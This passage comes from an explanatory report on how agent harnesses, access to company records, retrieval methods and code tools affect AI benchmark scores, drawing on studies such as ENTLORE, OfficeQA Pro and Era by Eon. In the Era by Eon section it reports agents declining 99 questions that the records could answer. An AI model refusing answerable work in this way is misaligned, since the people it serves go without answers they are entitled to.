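The specialized harness for ScienceAgentBench, a test of data analysis, made models consistently cheaper and more accurate, but the one for GAIA helped some models and hurt others. For two models picked at random, the one that does better in GAIA's general harness has only about a 58 percent chance of also doing better in the specialized one. If the two rankings were unrelated, the chance would be 50 percent.

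Gundlach and colleagues describe the analysis as a first pass. All the gains are relative to HAL's general harness, and many of the same harnesses would have looked far better against a baseline without tools. HAL typically has only two harnesses per benchmark, as *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) also notes, and most specialized harnesses appear on a single benchmark. With so little overlap, it is hard to tell a good harness from an easy test, even with the benchmark in the regression. The specialized harnesses may also fit their benchmarks so closely that they would do worse on similar work elsewhere. The data do not show which component of a harness produced the gain, so there is no separate figure for access.

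*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger and more systematic test that seems to reach the opposite conclusion. The researchers ran eight models on 54 benchmarks, testing each model both in a common harness and in the harness its developer supplies. After they controlled for benchmark difficulty, the range from the worst model to the best was 0.451 on a scale from 0 to 1, 5.2 times the range across harnesses.

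The two results are compatible because both depend on what the researchers compared. Shi and colleagues included very small models alongside the strongest ones, which widened the range between models, and used four capable general-purpose harnesses, which narrowed the range between harnesses. Gundlach and colleagues held price constant, which removed part of the difference between expensive and cheap models. A company choosing between two leading models may well find that the harness matters more, while one considering a much smaller model can expect the model to matter more.

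### One model, two scores

Changing the harness can change a model's score a lot, even when the model's access to an organization's data stays the same. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI released in September 2026, had a best score of 62.7 percent in the standard harness and 99.9 percent in a second harness, the Provider Adapter.

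The scores of 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent differ by 37.2 percentage points. In log-odds, they are ln(0.627/0.373), or 0.52, and ln(0.999/0.001), or 6.91, a difference of about 6.4. Most of that difference comes from the last few points before 100. If the higher score were actually 99.85 percent, which also rounds to 99.9, the difference would be 6.0. The score measures how few actions the model needs compared with people, rather than the share of games it solves, so these figures are not literally log-odds of success.

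The two best scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons before it acts. At the maximum setting, the adapter scored 98.6 percent, which reduces the gain to 35.9 points and 3.7 in log-odds. The gain in points was largest at the low setting, where the score rose from 17.5 to 98.0 percent, but the gain in log-odds was largest at the high setting, where the score rose from 54.8 to 99.9 percent.

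This effect comes from context management rather than private data, since neither harness contained company records or new facts about the games. In the standard harness, Astra carried forward only the notes it wrote. The adapter also kept the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and used *compaction*, which condenses a conversation when it gets too long.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the mechanism in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. Retaining the reasoning and compacting the history raised the score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, while the model produced a sixth as much output.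 OpenAI has an interest in high scores for its models, but ARC Prize's tests of Astra suggest the same effect.

Press coverage of Astra often compared its score of 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the standard harness, so the fair comparison is with the 62.7 percent Astra scored on that harness. By this measure, the change of model added 54.9 percentage points and the change of harness added 37.2. In log-odds, however, the harness had the larger effect, at 6.4 compared with 3.0 for the model. Anyone who connects a model to a company's records and changes the harness at the same time could easily mistake a harness effect of this size for the value of the records.

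### Why access has no single multiplier

If access raises a model's success rate on invoice queries from 10 to 80 percent, it multiplies the rate by 8. The same multiplier cannot apply to a task at which the model already succeeds half the time, because its success rate would then be 400 percent. Measuring the gain in log-odds avoids impossible rates, but the gain can still differ between tasks.

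The gain also changes with the model. *Beyond the Model* (2026) compares SWE-agent with a minimal harness on a set of software faults. SWE-agent added 9.6 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only 4.1 for its stronger successor, Claude 4 Sonnet. In another model family, the gain did not shrink steadily as the models improved. A possible explanation is that models in the middle gain the most, because weak models cannot use a complex harness reliably and strong ones hardly need it. A multiplier measured on one model may therefore be too high or too low for the next.

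The gains from separate kinds of access cannot be multiplied together, because they can overlap. If a search engine and a customer database both contain the fact that answers a query, the second adds nothing to the first. Davidson and colleagues suspect that returns diminish in this way when several enhancements serve the same task, but they lacked the data to test it.

Some of the most important gains start from zero. The valve manufacturer's agent settles no bills until it has permission to pay, after which it might settle 95 percent of them correctly. The ratio of the two rates is undefined, the log-odds start at minus infinity, and no amount of training compute would have produced the same result. Percentage points and growth in the set of tasks solved can both measure the change, but neither is a multiplier.

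## What private documents and records add

Without private records, as without the right to pay, an AI system's success rate on many tasks starts at or near zero. Read access let the valve manufacturer's agent explain the €7,560 invoice, but the supplier's email about "adjusted conditions" had to be in a mailbox the agent could open, and the agent's search had to return it. The agent then had to work out that a price increase from 1 June applied to a delivery on 9 June.

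Success on a question about an organization therefore depends on whether the evidence is reachable, whether the system finds it and whether the system uses it correctly. As a formula,

success rate = *r* × *f* × *u*

where *r* is the share of questions for which the system may open all the records it needs, *f* is the share of those for which it finds the evidence, and *u* is the share of those it then answers correctly. Suppose the agent gets 100 invoice queries. It may open the necessary records for 90 of them, finds the evidence for 60 of those 90, and answers 54 of those 60 correctly. Then *r* is 0.9, *f* is 0.67, *u* is 0.9, and the success rate is 54 percent.

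Different people control the three factors. Only the organization can raise *r*, by connecting more of its records. A better search engine raises *f*. A better model mainly raises *u*, although it may also write better search queries. Because the factors multiply, improving one helps little while another is close to zero. For example, connecting the mailbox doesn't help an agent whose search never returns emails. The formula ignores lucky guesses and questions that a system can answer from part of the evidence, both of which matter.

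### Connecting more sources

A small experiment in *ORBITAI* (Gupta, Kharatmol and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect of giving models access to more data, largely separate from the effect of search quality. The experiment used a fictional software team's workspace with three documents, 16 task records and 16 chat messages. It tested each model alone, then with passages from the documents, then as an agent that could also look up tasks and chat messages. Each document was only about 110 words long, and the search returned two of the three every time, so there was little to search through.

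On the 80 main questions, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite scored 23.1 percent alone, 60.0 percent with the documents and 86.3 percent with all three sources. Most of the 23.1 percent came from 16 questions that could not be answered from the workspace, on which the model got full marks for reporting that it didn't have the answer. On questions that needed at least two sources, it scored 0, 40.6 and 84.4 percent. A typical one asks for the owner of a feature, which is in the specification, and the due date, which is in the task tracker. With the documents alone, the model could get at most half marks on such a question unless it guessed the rest.

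Llama 3.2, a much smaller model, gained even more from the documents, rising from 5.0 to 50.6 percent. Tasks and chat then added less than 2 points. Both models had the same access to these records, but they had to request them through tools, and Llama probably did this badly.

Gupta and colleagues ran each question only once and scored answers by matching keywords. The third condition also let the model take extra steps in a loop, so the records may not account for all of Gemini's last 26 points.

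### Stated and unstated facts

A company's archive is far larger than three short documents, and much of what its employees know appears in none of them. In *ENTLORE*, Zheng, Wu and Liu (2026) built a test of 2,341 documents and 907 questions from a real company's routine records. They changed the names, shifted the dates and translated the text from Chinese.

The questions come in three kinds. For 469 of them, a single document states the answer. For another 204, the answer is spread across several documents. The remaining 234 depend on *hidden knowledge*, a relation that no document states but other records imply. For example, one report mentions that an engineer worked on a module, and other documents place that module within a project. No document records that the engineer worked on the project, though an employee would take it for granted. The Era by Eon benchmark also uses hidden knowledge.

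Zheng and colleagues derived the correct answers from staff tables and operational records that the tested systems never saw. They used these to build a network of people, modules and projects, then added rules that human reviewers had approved, such as the rule that work on a module counts as work on the project that contains it. A program computed each answer from the network. For the third kind of question, another program checked that no released document revealed the relation under any of the names in use.

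Eight models from six developers took the test, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their average accuracy in three of the conditions was as follows.

| Where the answer is | Closed-book | Keyword search | Gold documents | Keyword search ÷ gold documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated in one document | 0.6% | 62.4% | 87.4% | 0.71 |
| Stated in parts across several documents | 0.0% | 51.4% | 93.8% | 0.55 |
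| Not stated in any document | 7.9% | 34.0% | 69.6% | 0.49 |

Models rarely failed to combine stated facts once they had the right documents, and they did slightly better on these questions than on simple lookups. Almost all the loss came from search. Scores were 42 points lower with keyword search than with the right documents, and only 6 points short of perfect with the right documents. For unstated facts, these gaps were 36 and 30 points. Perfect search would therefore remove most of the loss for stated facts but only about half of it for unstated ones.

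The closed-book score of 7.9 percent on unstated facts may come from guessing, so it is not evidence that the models knew anything about the company. Five of the eight models scored exactly 7.7 percent, which is what 18 correct answers out of 234 would give, possibly because the same few questions are easy to guess.

Models given the gold documents missed 30 percent of the unstated facts, but this figure overstates their difficulty in drawing inferences. The prompt barred them from asserting anything that wasn't in the pages they had read, and the answers to these questions were left out of the documents by design. In about a fifth of the completely wrong answers, the model answered that the documents didn't contain the fact. The conflict was worst for eight questions about how many people worked on a project. Models listed the right people, whom an employee could have counted, but declined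 to give a total because no document gave one.

### Estimating the search step

Zheng and colleagues limited the main test to questions whose evidence is in the released documents, so *r* is 1. If the score with gold documents fairly measures *u*, dividing the keyword-search score by it should give *f*. For questions about facts spread across several documents, 51.4 divided by 93.8 is 0.55, which suggests that keyword search finds the evidence for about 55 percent of them.

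This estimate is rough, partly because the models worked differently in the two conditions. With keyword search, a model received the top-ranked passages and answered in a single step. With gold documents, it received the file locations and opened the files page by page in an agent loop. The researchers also turned off step-by-step reasoning for five of the eight models, only in the keyword condition, because these models often returned empty answers in a first run.

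The gold documents also exclude the irrelevant passages that any search returns along with the right ones. Some failures counted in the ratio as search failures may therefore be failures to pick out the right passage from the irrelevant ones.

Success at finding evidence is also related to success at using it. For the unstated facts, Zheng and colleagues checked the search results directly and found that at least one of keyword search and search by meaning had returned every gold document in 30 percent of cases, whereas the ratio in the table puts the share found at 49 percent. Part of the gap arises because models sometimes succeed without all the gold documents. With keyword search, they still got 25.1 percent of the remaining cases right. The cases where search found every gold document were also easier, since models given the gold documents scored 82 percent on them and 64 percent on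 the rest.

### Why the agents lost to keyword search

The same models also used four other methods of getting information from the documents. The first was an ordinary search by meaning. The second, agentic retrieval, let an agent repeat that search with new queries and open pages. The third, *GraphRAG*, used a network of the people, projects and other things in the archive, with summaries, which a language model had built in advance. The fourth, the *LLM wiki*, let an agent browse linked pages with descriptions, which software had made from the documents.

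| Access | Stated in one document | Stated across several | Not stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 62.4% | 51.4% | 34.0% |
| Search by meaning | 46.1% | 32.5% | 18.9% |
| Agent that searches by meaning | 48.5% | 35.6% | 13.5% |
| Agent that browses a wiki | 61.7% | 52.5% | 27.7% |
| GraphRAG | 63.2% | 45.3% | 36.2% |

An agent with up to 30 rounds of searching and reading did worse than a single keyword search, mainly because it could not search by keyword. It used the same index of embeddings as the ordinary search by meaning, and did slightly better than that search on stated facts. The agent that browsed the wiki ran in the same kind of loop and came close to keyword search or beat it on stated facts, so the loop itself did not cause the weaker result.

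Company records are full of exact strings, such as project nicknames, module names and ticket codes, which search by meaning handles poorly. The results fit this explanation, since most of the overall gap came from questions for which only keyword search returned all the gold documents. When both kinds of search returned them all, models scored 75.7 percent with keyword search and 72.1 percent with search by meaning.

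The agent did worse on the unstated facts than even the single search by meaning. Its limit of 900 seconds and 400,000 tokens per question may have contributed, because the researchers counted an answer as wrong if the agent ran out of either before submitting it. They didn't test an agent with a good keyword search, the setup many companies would deploy.

Organizing the archive in advance helped most with questions about certain relationships. On 42 questions about which department something belonged to, GraphRAG, which organizes the archive this way, scored 53 percent, while keyword search scored 2 percent. On questions that required matching work on modules to projects, no retrieval method exceeded 34 percent, although models given the documents needed to answer scored 66 percent.

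Small differences in the table deserve little weight. When Zheng and colleagues compared results for 176 questions on the original Chinese records and the released English version, accuracy differed by 28 percentage points with keyword search and 19 with GraphRAG, but hardly changed with search by meaning. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the released test can separate broad groups of methods but cannot rank close competitors, and that keyword search's lead could be quite different inside the company.

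### Connecting the records or changing the model

For facts stated in one document, keyword search raised average accuracy by about 62 points over the closed-book condition. With search, the best of the eight models scored 64.9 percent and the worst 59.3, a spread of less than 6 points. GPT-5.4 scored 63.0 percent, and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini scored 61.9. For such questions, a company would gain about eleven times as much accuracy from connecting its records as from replacing the worst of these models with the best.

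The comparison favors access because no model could otherwise have known facts about a private company under invented names. Any test made up entirely of such questions will show a very large gain from access. The same access would add far less in a job where only one task in ten depends on company records. The eight models were also all fairly capable, which narrows the differences between them.

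Access to records seems to make models perform more alike on simple lookups, but the choice of model matters more when the system has to do more of the work itself. In the small workspace of Gupta and colleagues, Llama was 6 points behind Gemini on single-source questions when software placed the documents in its context. The gap was 31 points when both models had to operate tools. The ENTLORE results are similar: on unstated facts, the range between models was 5.5 points with keyword search and 21.5 points when they had to browse the wiki.

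### A public archive as a stand-in for a private one

Companies seldom let outsiders publish tests built on their archives. *OfficeQA Pro* (Opsahl-Ong, Singhvi and colleagues, 2026), from the data software company Databricks, instead uses a public archive of the bulletins that the US Treasury has published since 1939. The archive has about 89,000 pages and over 26 million numbers. Many of the bulletins are scans of paper documents with nested tables and long footnotes, and later issues often revise earlier figures. The test has 133 questions, most of which require calculation, and an answer must match the correct number exactly.

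Leading models answered under 5 percent of the questions from memory and under 12 percent with web access. Agents with access to the archive averaged 34.1 percent. The systems differed somewhat, since the agents could also run code and the shell commands in their developers' harnesses. The score from memory is low partly because the researchers had removed questions that models could answer that way.

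The score with web access was low even though anyone can download the bulletins. A model hasn't necessarily learned what a public document says, and it can't always find the contents on the web. Facts from popular pages are easier for models. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) tested 34 models on 9,045 questions whose answers are lists drawn from Wikipedia tables, such as award nominations. The best model without extended reasoning scored just under 37 percent from memory on a measure that penalizes both missing and invented entries. Every model scored much higher when given the source page, so documents help even with facts that a model could have learned.

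OfficeQA Pro also has a gold-document condition, in which the agent gets only the pages it needs. In another comparison, the researchers replaced the original PDFs with *parsed* versions, which contain the text and tables that a Databricks program extracted from them.

| What the agent received | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole archive, original PDFs | 48.1% | 36.1% | 18.1% | 34.1% |
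| Whole archive, parsed | 54.1% | 56.4% | 29.3% | 46.6% |
| Right pages only, original PDFs | 60.9% | 54.9% | 39.1% | 51.6% |
| Right pages only, parsed | 66.9% | 65.4% | 46.6% | 59.6% |

Because the same agents ran in all four conditions, the ratio of two scores is a better estimate of *f* here than in ENTLORE. The ratio is 34.1 divided by 51.6, or about 66 percent, with the original PDFs and 78 percent with parsed documents. Parsing also raised the score on the right pages from 51.6 to 59.6 percent, so it improved both finding and use. An agent that misreads a table heading in a scan may not recognize the table it needs, and even if it does, it may copy the wrong number.

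GPT-5.4 gained slightly more accuracy from having the entire archive parsed than from being given the right pages as PDFs. Better parsing also made the agents four to nine times as fast. Databricks summarizes the accuracy improvement as 16.1 percent, but this figure matches only the two conditions in which agents were given the right pages. On the whole archive, which a real agent would have to work with, accuracy improved by 12.5 to 62.4 percent, depending on the model.

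Databricks sells the parsing program, which gained an advantage when the researchers removed the hidden text that many of the PDFs contained. Without that text, the agents had to read every page as an image. The program would probably help less with an archive of ordinary digital files, though many firms do keep decades of scanned contracts and invoices.

The agents were faster and more accurate than the people the researchers tested on the same work. Their score of 34 percent is low because the task is difficult, and it does not mean that an employee would do better.

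The Treasury archive lacks some features of private records. Its bulletins were written for outside readers, so they define their terms, and readers don't have to know which nickname refers to which project. The agent also has permission to read everything. A company's agent would encounter both difficult tables like those in OfficeQA Pro and unstated relations like those in ENTLORE, but no published test described here combines the two.

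### Newer scores

When the original benchmark launched in late 2025, Databricks reported that the best systems answered only about 40 percent of the hardest questions correctly. By May 2026, GPT-5.5 had reached 50 percent, according to OpenAI's *Databricks brings GPT‑5.5 to enterprise agent workflows* (2026), a customer story and therefore partly advertising. The story also claims that GPT-5.5 made 46 percent fewer errors than GPT-5.4. That figure must refer to a different comparison, because an improvement from GPT-5.4's 36.1 percent to 50 percent would reduce errors by only about a fifth.

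Databricks' *Introducing OfficeQA Pro V2* describes a successor test with 90 questions about federal accounts from 1793 to 2024. Each question draws on an average of 6.7 documents, up from about two in the earlier test. Four leading models (Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) averaged 37.5 percent in their developers' harnesses. They averaged 52.8 percent in Databricks' own product, which parses the documents first. The best of eleven academic teams in a competition reached 63.3 percent.

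The two versions have different questions and documents, so their scores do not form a single trend. Newer models score higher on the first version, but a harder archive brought their scores back down. The Databricks product changes both the parser and the harness, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the 15-point gain. Switching to the product also cut the average cost per question to about a ninth of the $37.36 that Fable 5 cost in its developer's harness, where it tended to get stuck trying to parse many documents. The lower figure excludes the initial cost of parsing the archive.

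### Correct answers with poor evidence

A clerk who has to approve an agent's answer needs to see where it came from. *DocScope* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can show this. Each model received a complete document, averaging 51 pages, and had to name the relevant pages, mark the relevant areas on them, state the facts it found there and then answer. Human annotators had prepared a correct version of every step for 1,124 questions.

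Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest accuracy, at 78.9 percent, but no model had complete supporting evidence for more than 29 percent of its correct answers. Models were worst at marking the exact area of a page, which clerks often don't need, so the 29 percent reflects a stricter standard than most workplaces would require. Only 68.7 percent of the facts Gemini extracted from the right pages agreed with the annotators' evidence, which is a more serious weakness. When Feng and colleagues supplied the evidence directly, reading it accurately remained the main difficulty.

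A test that scores only the final answer counts all of these successes as correct use. An agent that approves every invoice it receives would pass such a test whenever the invoices happened to be right.

### Outsiders with the same files

A comparison of programmers gives a rough human measure of how much context is worth beyond access to files. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, compared maintainers of METR's own software with outside contractors working on the same issues. The contractors were experienced programmers but new to the project, and they took between 5 and 18 times as long as the maintainers.

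Both groups could open the code, so access to it does not explain the difference. The maintainers already knew where to look, why earlier programmers had made certain choices and what a finished fix should look like. The contractors had to work this out from the files, which did not necessarily contain it. Familiarity may not explain the whole gap, because maintainers may also be unusually good at that type of work, and the comparison covered only a few issues.

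AI agents' results on these issues were more consistent with the contractors' times than with the maintainers'. One would expect this, because an agent that has just received access to a company's files is like a new contractor, who can read everything but isn't yet familiar with it. If an agent could acquire a maintainer's familiarity, for example from notes it writes for itself, the gain might be much larger than any of the document tests suggest, because they measure how a system performs when it first gets access.

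### When more context makes things worse

Developers already try to pass on this familiarity in writing. Many software projects now include a file for coding agents, called AGENTS.md, that describes how the project is organized, how to run its tests and which rules to follow. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026), Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues tested whether such files work. They ran several coding agents on real software issues without a context file, with one written by a language model and, where one existed, with the developers' own file.

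Files written by a model lowered the success rate by about 3 percent on average, and files written by developers raised it by about 4 percent. Both made the agents roughly a fifth more expensive to run. The agents followed the instructions, running more tests and reading more of the project, but much of this extra work did not help them solve the issue. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend including only what an agent needs.

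The generated files mostly repeated what the agents could find elsewhere in the project, and they became useful when the researchers deleted the project's other documentation. A summary of reachable documents leaves *r* unchanged and can lower *u* by giving the agent more rules to satisfy. The large gains in ENTLORE come from facts that a model cannot get any other way. Both effects in the study are small enough that they might disappear or change sign with other models and projects, but the study is good evidence against the assumption that more context always helps.

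More context can also change how a system fails. Zheng and colleagues tested systems on questions about unstated facts. Of the completely wrong answers, 53 percent of those from keyword search stated that the fact was missing, compared with only 6 percent of those from GraphRAG. GraphRAG was slightly more accurate on average, but its mistakes looked much more like real answers.

A clerk who reads every reply loses a few minutes when the agent answers "I don't know." A confident wrong answer can do much more harm, particularly if the agent has write permission. A company that compares two ways of connecting the agent to its archive by accuracy alone could therefore choose the more harmful one.

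## What software tools add, and when they add nothing

In the valve example, a script compared 1,900 order lines with invoices and delivery dates and found 31 more orders with an outdated price. The agent could already read those lines, but it could not have compared them reliably by reading. Software tools can therefore raise effective capability even when an organization gives the agent access to no more records.

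### What a model lacks

A language model does arithmetic by producing digits as text and may get one wrong in a long sum, while a program adds the same numbers correctly every time. Programs are also better at reading large numbers of records, because a script can go through every one and return only the total.

Tools can supply current information, such as this morning's orders. They can also check the model's work, for example by running a program the model has written or recomputing a total from the original invoices. A check is useful only if it can show that the model's answer is wrong and the model then corrects the answer.

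A simple identity limits what any tool can add. Suppose an agent attempts the same tasks with and without a tool. A task is *repaired* if the agent fails it without the tool and succeeds with it, and *broken* if the reverse happens. Then

change in accuracy = share repaired − share broken

An agent that already gets most sums right has few errors for a calculator to correct, but it can turn many right answers into wrong ones if it uses the calculator badly.

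### The same records, with and without code

Two papers from September 2026 on Era by Eon, a benchmark built by the company Eon, show how much code execution can matter. In the earlier one, Gruenbaum and colleagues tested nine models without letting them run code. On average, the models answered 92.6 percent of questions that only filter records by a condition, 11.1 percent of those about ranking and order, and 3.7 percent of those in which each lookup depends on the previous one. No model found the median time to resolve a support ticket, which requires reading every ticket and sorting the times, although the fictional company had only 240 tickets.

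In most of the 330 failed runs, the agent gave no answer. In 99 it declined a question that the records could answer, and in 106 it ended without answering. It gave a wrong answer in 119 and a malformed answer in the other six. Each run had a limit of 25 turns and 40 tool calls.

In *Era by Eon*, Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues (2026) then tested agents that could run code. They wrote 27 questions about a larger fictional company with 250 customers and 3,000 tickets, and ran six models in two harnesses. Both harnesses gave read-only access to the same simulated products and allowed a similar number of turns, 165 in one and 150 in the other. The second harness could also run Python scripts that requested records directly from the products.

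One question is what percentage of customers in each of three size classes has at least one urgent ticket still open. The answer counts as correct only if all three percentages are right. Without code, the agent may have to page through the tickets in results of up to 32,000 characters. If each ticket took 300 characters, the 3,000 tickets would fill at least 29 such results. The model would then have to match every open urgent ticket to a customer, count each customer once and divide by the number of customers in the class. With code, a short script does all of this and returns only three numbers to the context.

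| Model | Correct with code (of 27) | Correct without code (of 27) | Change due to code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22 | 1 | +21 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 24 | 8 | +16 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8 | 0 | +8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 | Not tested | Unknown |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 25 | Not tested | Unknown |

Each model had only one attempt per question. The gains of 16 answers for Astra and 21 for Sol are still far too large to be chance, but the gap between 25 and 22 is weak evidence of which of the top four models is best. The totals also don't show whether Astra missed any questions with code that it answered without it. At least 5 of the 8 questions it answered without code must be among the 24 it answered with code, so it answered between 16 and 19 questions only when it had code.

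The two harnesses are separate programs, so something besides code could have contributed to the gains. But the questions require the operations that agents without code did worst at in the earlier paper, and a script performs these operations directly. Gruenbaum and colleagues also consider code the likely explanation.

DeepSeek-V3.2 had the same Python tool as Astra and gained nothing from it. To use the tool, a model has to find the right requests in each product's API, page through the results, match customers across systems and fix its script when it fails. The paper does not explain DeepSeek's result. But on a different set of questions in the paper, DeepSeek with code reached the turn limit without answering in 19 of 24 runs, which suggests that it kept working but could not finish.

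### A promise on a recorded call

For each of the 27 questions, either the question itself or a company document states every rule needed to answer it. Gruenbaum and colleagues added eight questions that depend on hidden knowledge, as some ENTLORE questions do. In all eight, the record an agent would naturally check first is misleading or incomplete.

In one task, an agent has to use three systems to find out what service credit (a discount for poor service) a customer called Dovewood Analytics is owed.

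1. Salesforce, which holds the contracts, has one for Dovewood. It runs from 19 September 2023 to 19 September 2024 and lists a service credit of 0 percent. An agent that stops here answers that Dovewood is owed nothing.
2. Gong, which holds recorded calls, has 23 with Dovewood. At the end of the call on 22 August 2024, a salesperson promises a credit of five points for every calendar month of the contract in which Dovewood had to open an urgent ticket, up to a maximum of fifteen. The credit is to run from the first such month. She adds that the promise is not in the contract paperwork yet.
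3. Zendesk, which holds support tickets, has eleven from Dovewood. Four are urgent, and Dovewood opened them in December 2023 and in March, May and September 2024.
4. Four months at five points each make 20, so the maximum applies and the credit is 15 percent.
5. From December 2023 to the end of the contract in September 2024 is ten months.

The arithmetic is easy enough to do without a script. The question is hard because the agent has to look for a promise among the calls, though neither the question nor the contract mentions one. The six models, each given three attempts in each of two harnesses, answered the question correctly in 10 of 36 runs.

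Code did not help the two best models on the eight questions. Claude Fable 5.1 got 18 of 24 runs right without code, the best result of any agent, and 15 with it. GPT-6 Astra got 13 right without code and 12 with it. These differences are small enough to be chance, so they are not evidence that code does harm. Claude Sonnet 5 got 6 right both with and without code, although it had answered 25 of the 27 earlier questions with code.

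On two of the eight questions, the agents gave only one right answer in 72 runs. In one question, a customer received several versions of a renewal offer and signed one. Each version states when its price expires, and only one was still valid on the signing date. In the other, an old engineering project and its replacement both list planned work, and the agent has to notice that the old project is no longer being updated.

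The best two models made 7 to 17 tool calls per run on these two questions, compared with 17 to 109 on the other six, and always gave an answer. They probably stopped after finding a plausible value in the first record they opened. A script can read every offer in a second, but the model has to identify that the choice of offer might matter before it writes that script.

The strongest models did better when the records contained a clear sign of the right answer. In one question, a deal appears in two sales systems with different amounts, and a field in one system identifies the other as the one the company relies on. Fable answered correctly in all six of its runs. Another question asks the agent to work out from an old report how the company calculates its expected sales, then repeat the calculation on today's records. Fable and Astra answered correctly in every run, with and without code,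 and no other model answered correctly in any run.

All eight questions concern one generated company. The benchmark's software adds the promise as the last remark of a call about something else, using the same words for every company. This makes the promise more abrupt and more explicit than most real ones. Nobody has measured how well people do on these questions.

Scientific work is similarly divided between calculating and choosing which data to calculate from. *EarthVerse* (Cui, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 405 investigations of natural disasters, giving them Python and a median of 34 files per investigation. The mathematics was deliberately elementary. In a task about the 2021 Pacific Northwest heat wave, for example, the agent must distinguish an hourly temperature record from a coarser summary and use the right one throughout. The best of 25 systems got an average of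 84.65 percent of the required parts of an answer right. Getting at least 95 percent of the parts right was much less common, and no system did so in more than 34.81 percent of the investigations.

### Tools that repeat what a model can do

In *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied two agents, Thyme and DeepEyesV2, that answer questions about images. Both write short programs that crop or enlarge the image or do a calculation. In one example, an agent had to name the material of a glove in a photograph. It answered after writing a program that reloaded and displayed the same photograph. A model without tools answered correctly at the first attempt.

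The researchers compared each agent with the same agent instructed not to write code, and with a separate model that they had trained on similar data without examples of tool use. At least one of these two alternatives also solved 93.2 percent of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, and 96.0 percent of those that Thyme solved with tools.

These figures somewhat understate how much the tools did, because a problem counts as solvable without tools if either alternative solves it. A narrower test covers only the problems on which an agent called a tool, and compares the agent only with itself without tools.

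| Agent | Right both ways | Wrong both ways | Repaired | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyesV2 | 52.3% | 29.0% | 9.3% | 9.4% |
| Thyme | 71.3% | 20.3% | 4.5% | 4.0% |

By this measure, DeepEyesV2 without tools solved about 85 percent of the problems it solved with them, and Thyme about 94 percent. But the tools also turned about as many right answers wrong as wrong answers right, so accuracy with tools fell by 0.1 points for DeepEyesV2 and rose by 0.5 for Thyme. Many of these changes may be due to chance, on problems the models could have gotten right or wrong with or without tools.

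Guo and colleagues also edited completed runs to find out which part of a tool call mattered. When they kept DeepEyesV2's request but blanked out the result, the agent's answers stayed right or wrong as before in 90.0 percent of cases. When they kept the result but removed the request, the figure was 82.8 percent, about the same as with no tool use. Writing the request seems to have affected DeepEyesV2's answers more than the result did. Thyme's answers depended slightly more on the result.

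The tools did help on some tests. On questions about charts, DeepEyesV2 scored 88.1 percent with them and 83.3 percent without, although it did worse with them on one test of reading text in images. Both agents are smaller than current leading models, and a stronger model might better judge when to crop or calculate.

These results are compatible with the large gains from code in the Era benchmark. An image agent already has the photograph in its context, so a program that displays or crops it mostly returns what the model already has. The model could also answer most of the questions unaided, so there were few wrong answers to correct. In Era, the 3,000 support tickets were not in Astra's context, and it could not have counted them reliably if they had been. Without code, it failed 19 of the 27 questions.

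Exact computation can make as large a difference as exhaustive reading. In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026) tested models on 158 multiple-choice questions about water chemistry. The wrong options typically differ from the right one only in the last digit, so estimating does not help. Without tools, no model got more than 46.2 percent right, and always choosing the most common answer letter would have scored 32.9 percent. With a chemistry simulator, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged about 90 percent, a gain of at least 44 points, because the simulator solves equations that a model cannot solve to four digits in text.

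### The tool-use tax

Giving a model a tool it doesn't need can lower the model's accuracy. In *Are Tools All We Need?*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) use the term *tool-use tax* for the accuracy lost through the process of calling tools. They gave three models school mathematics problems, most of which had extra sentences that were on topic but irrelevant to the solution. They changed one part of the set-up at a time to separate the causes of the loss.

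| Condition | GPT-4.1-mini | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning, no tools | 90.7% | 91.4% | 85.4% |
| Prompt in the format for tool calls, no tools | 86.8% | 78.6% | 84.8% |
| Tool calls that return a placeholder | 48.8% | 50.9% | 30.6% |
| Working calculator | 76.6% | 75.8% | 52.1% |
| Calculator that returns the correct final answer | 82.2% | 93.4% | 89.2% |

The new prompt format lowered GPT-4.1-mini's score by 4 points, and the tool calls lowered it by another 38. Real results from the calculator then raised it by 28, for a net loss of 14. The smallest model lost 33 points overall. Even when every call returned the correct final answer, GPT-4.1-mini did worse than it had without a calculator.

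The net loss is more informative than its division into parts, because a calculator that returns nothing useful may mislead a model in ways that a working one would not. The 38-point estimate of the loss from making tool calls is therefore probably too high, and the 28-point estimate of the calculator's benefit is too high by the same amount. The irrelevant sentences are not the main cause of the net loss. On what appear to be the original problems, without those sentences, GPT-4.1-mini scored 93.2 percent without tools and 75.4 percent with them, a slightly larger gap than the overall one.

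Zhang, Xiong and colleagues suspect that the agents often stopped before finishing all the calculations. An agent has to decide after every result whether to continue, whereas a model that reasons in text writes one step after another. The loss was much smaller, between 0.6 and 2.5 points, on questions that required finding facts in several passages. All three models are small or fairly old, so the size of the loss may not carry over to current leading models, which developers have trained more heavily on tool calls.

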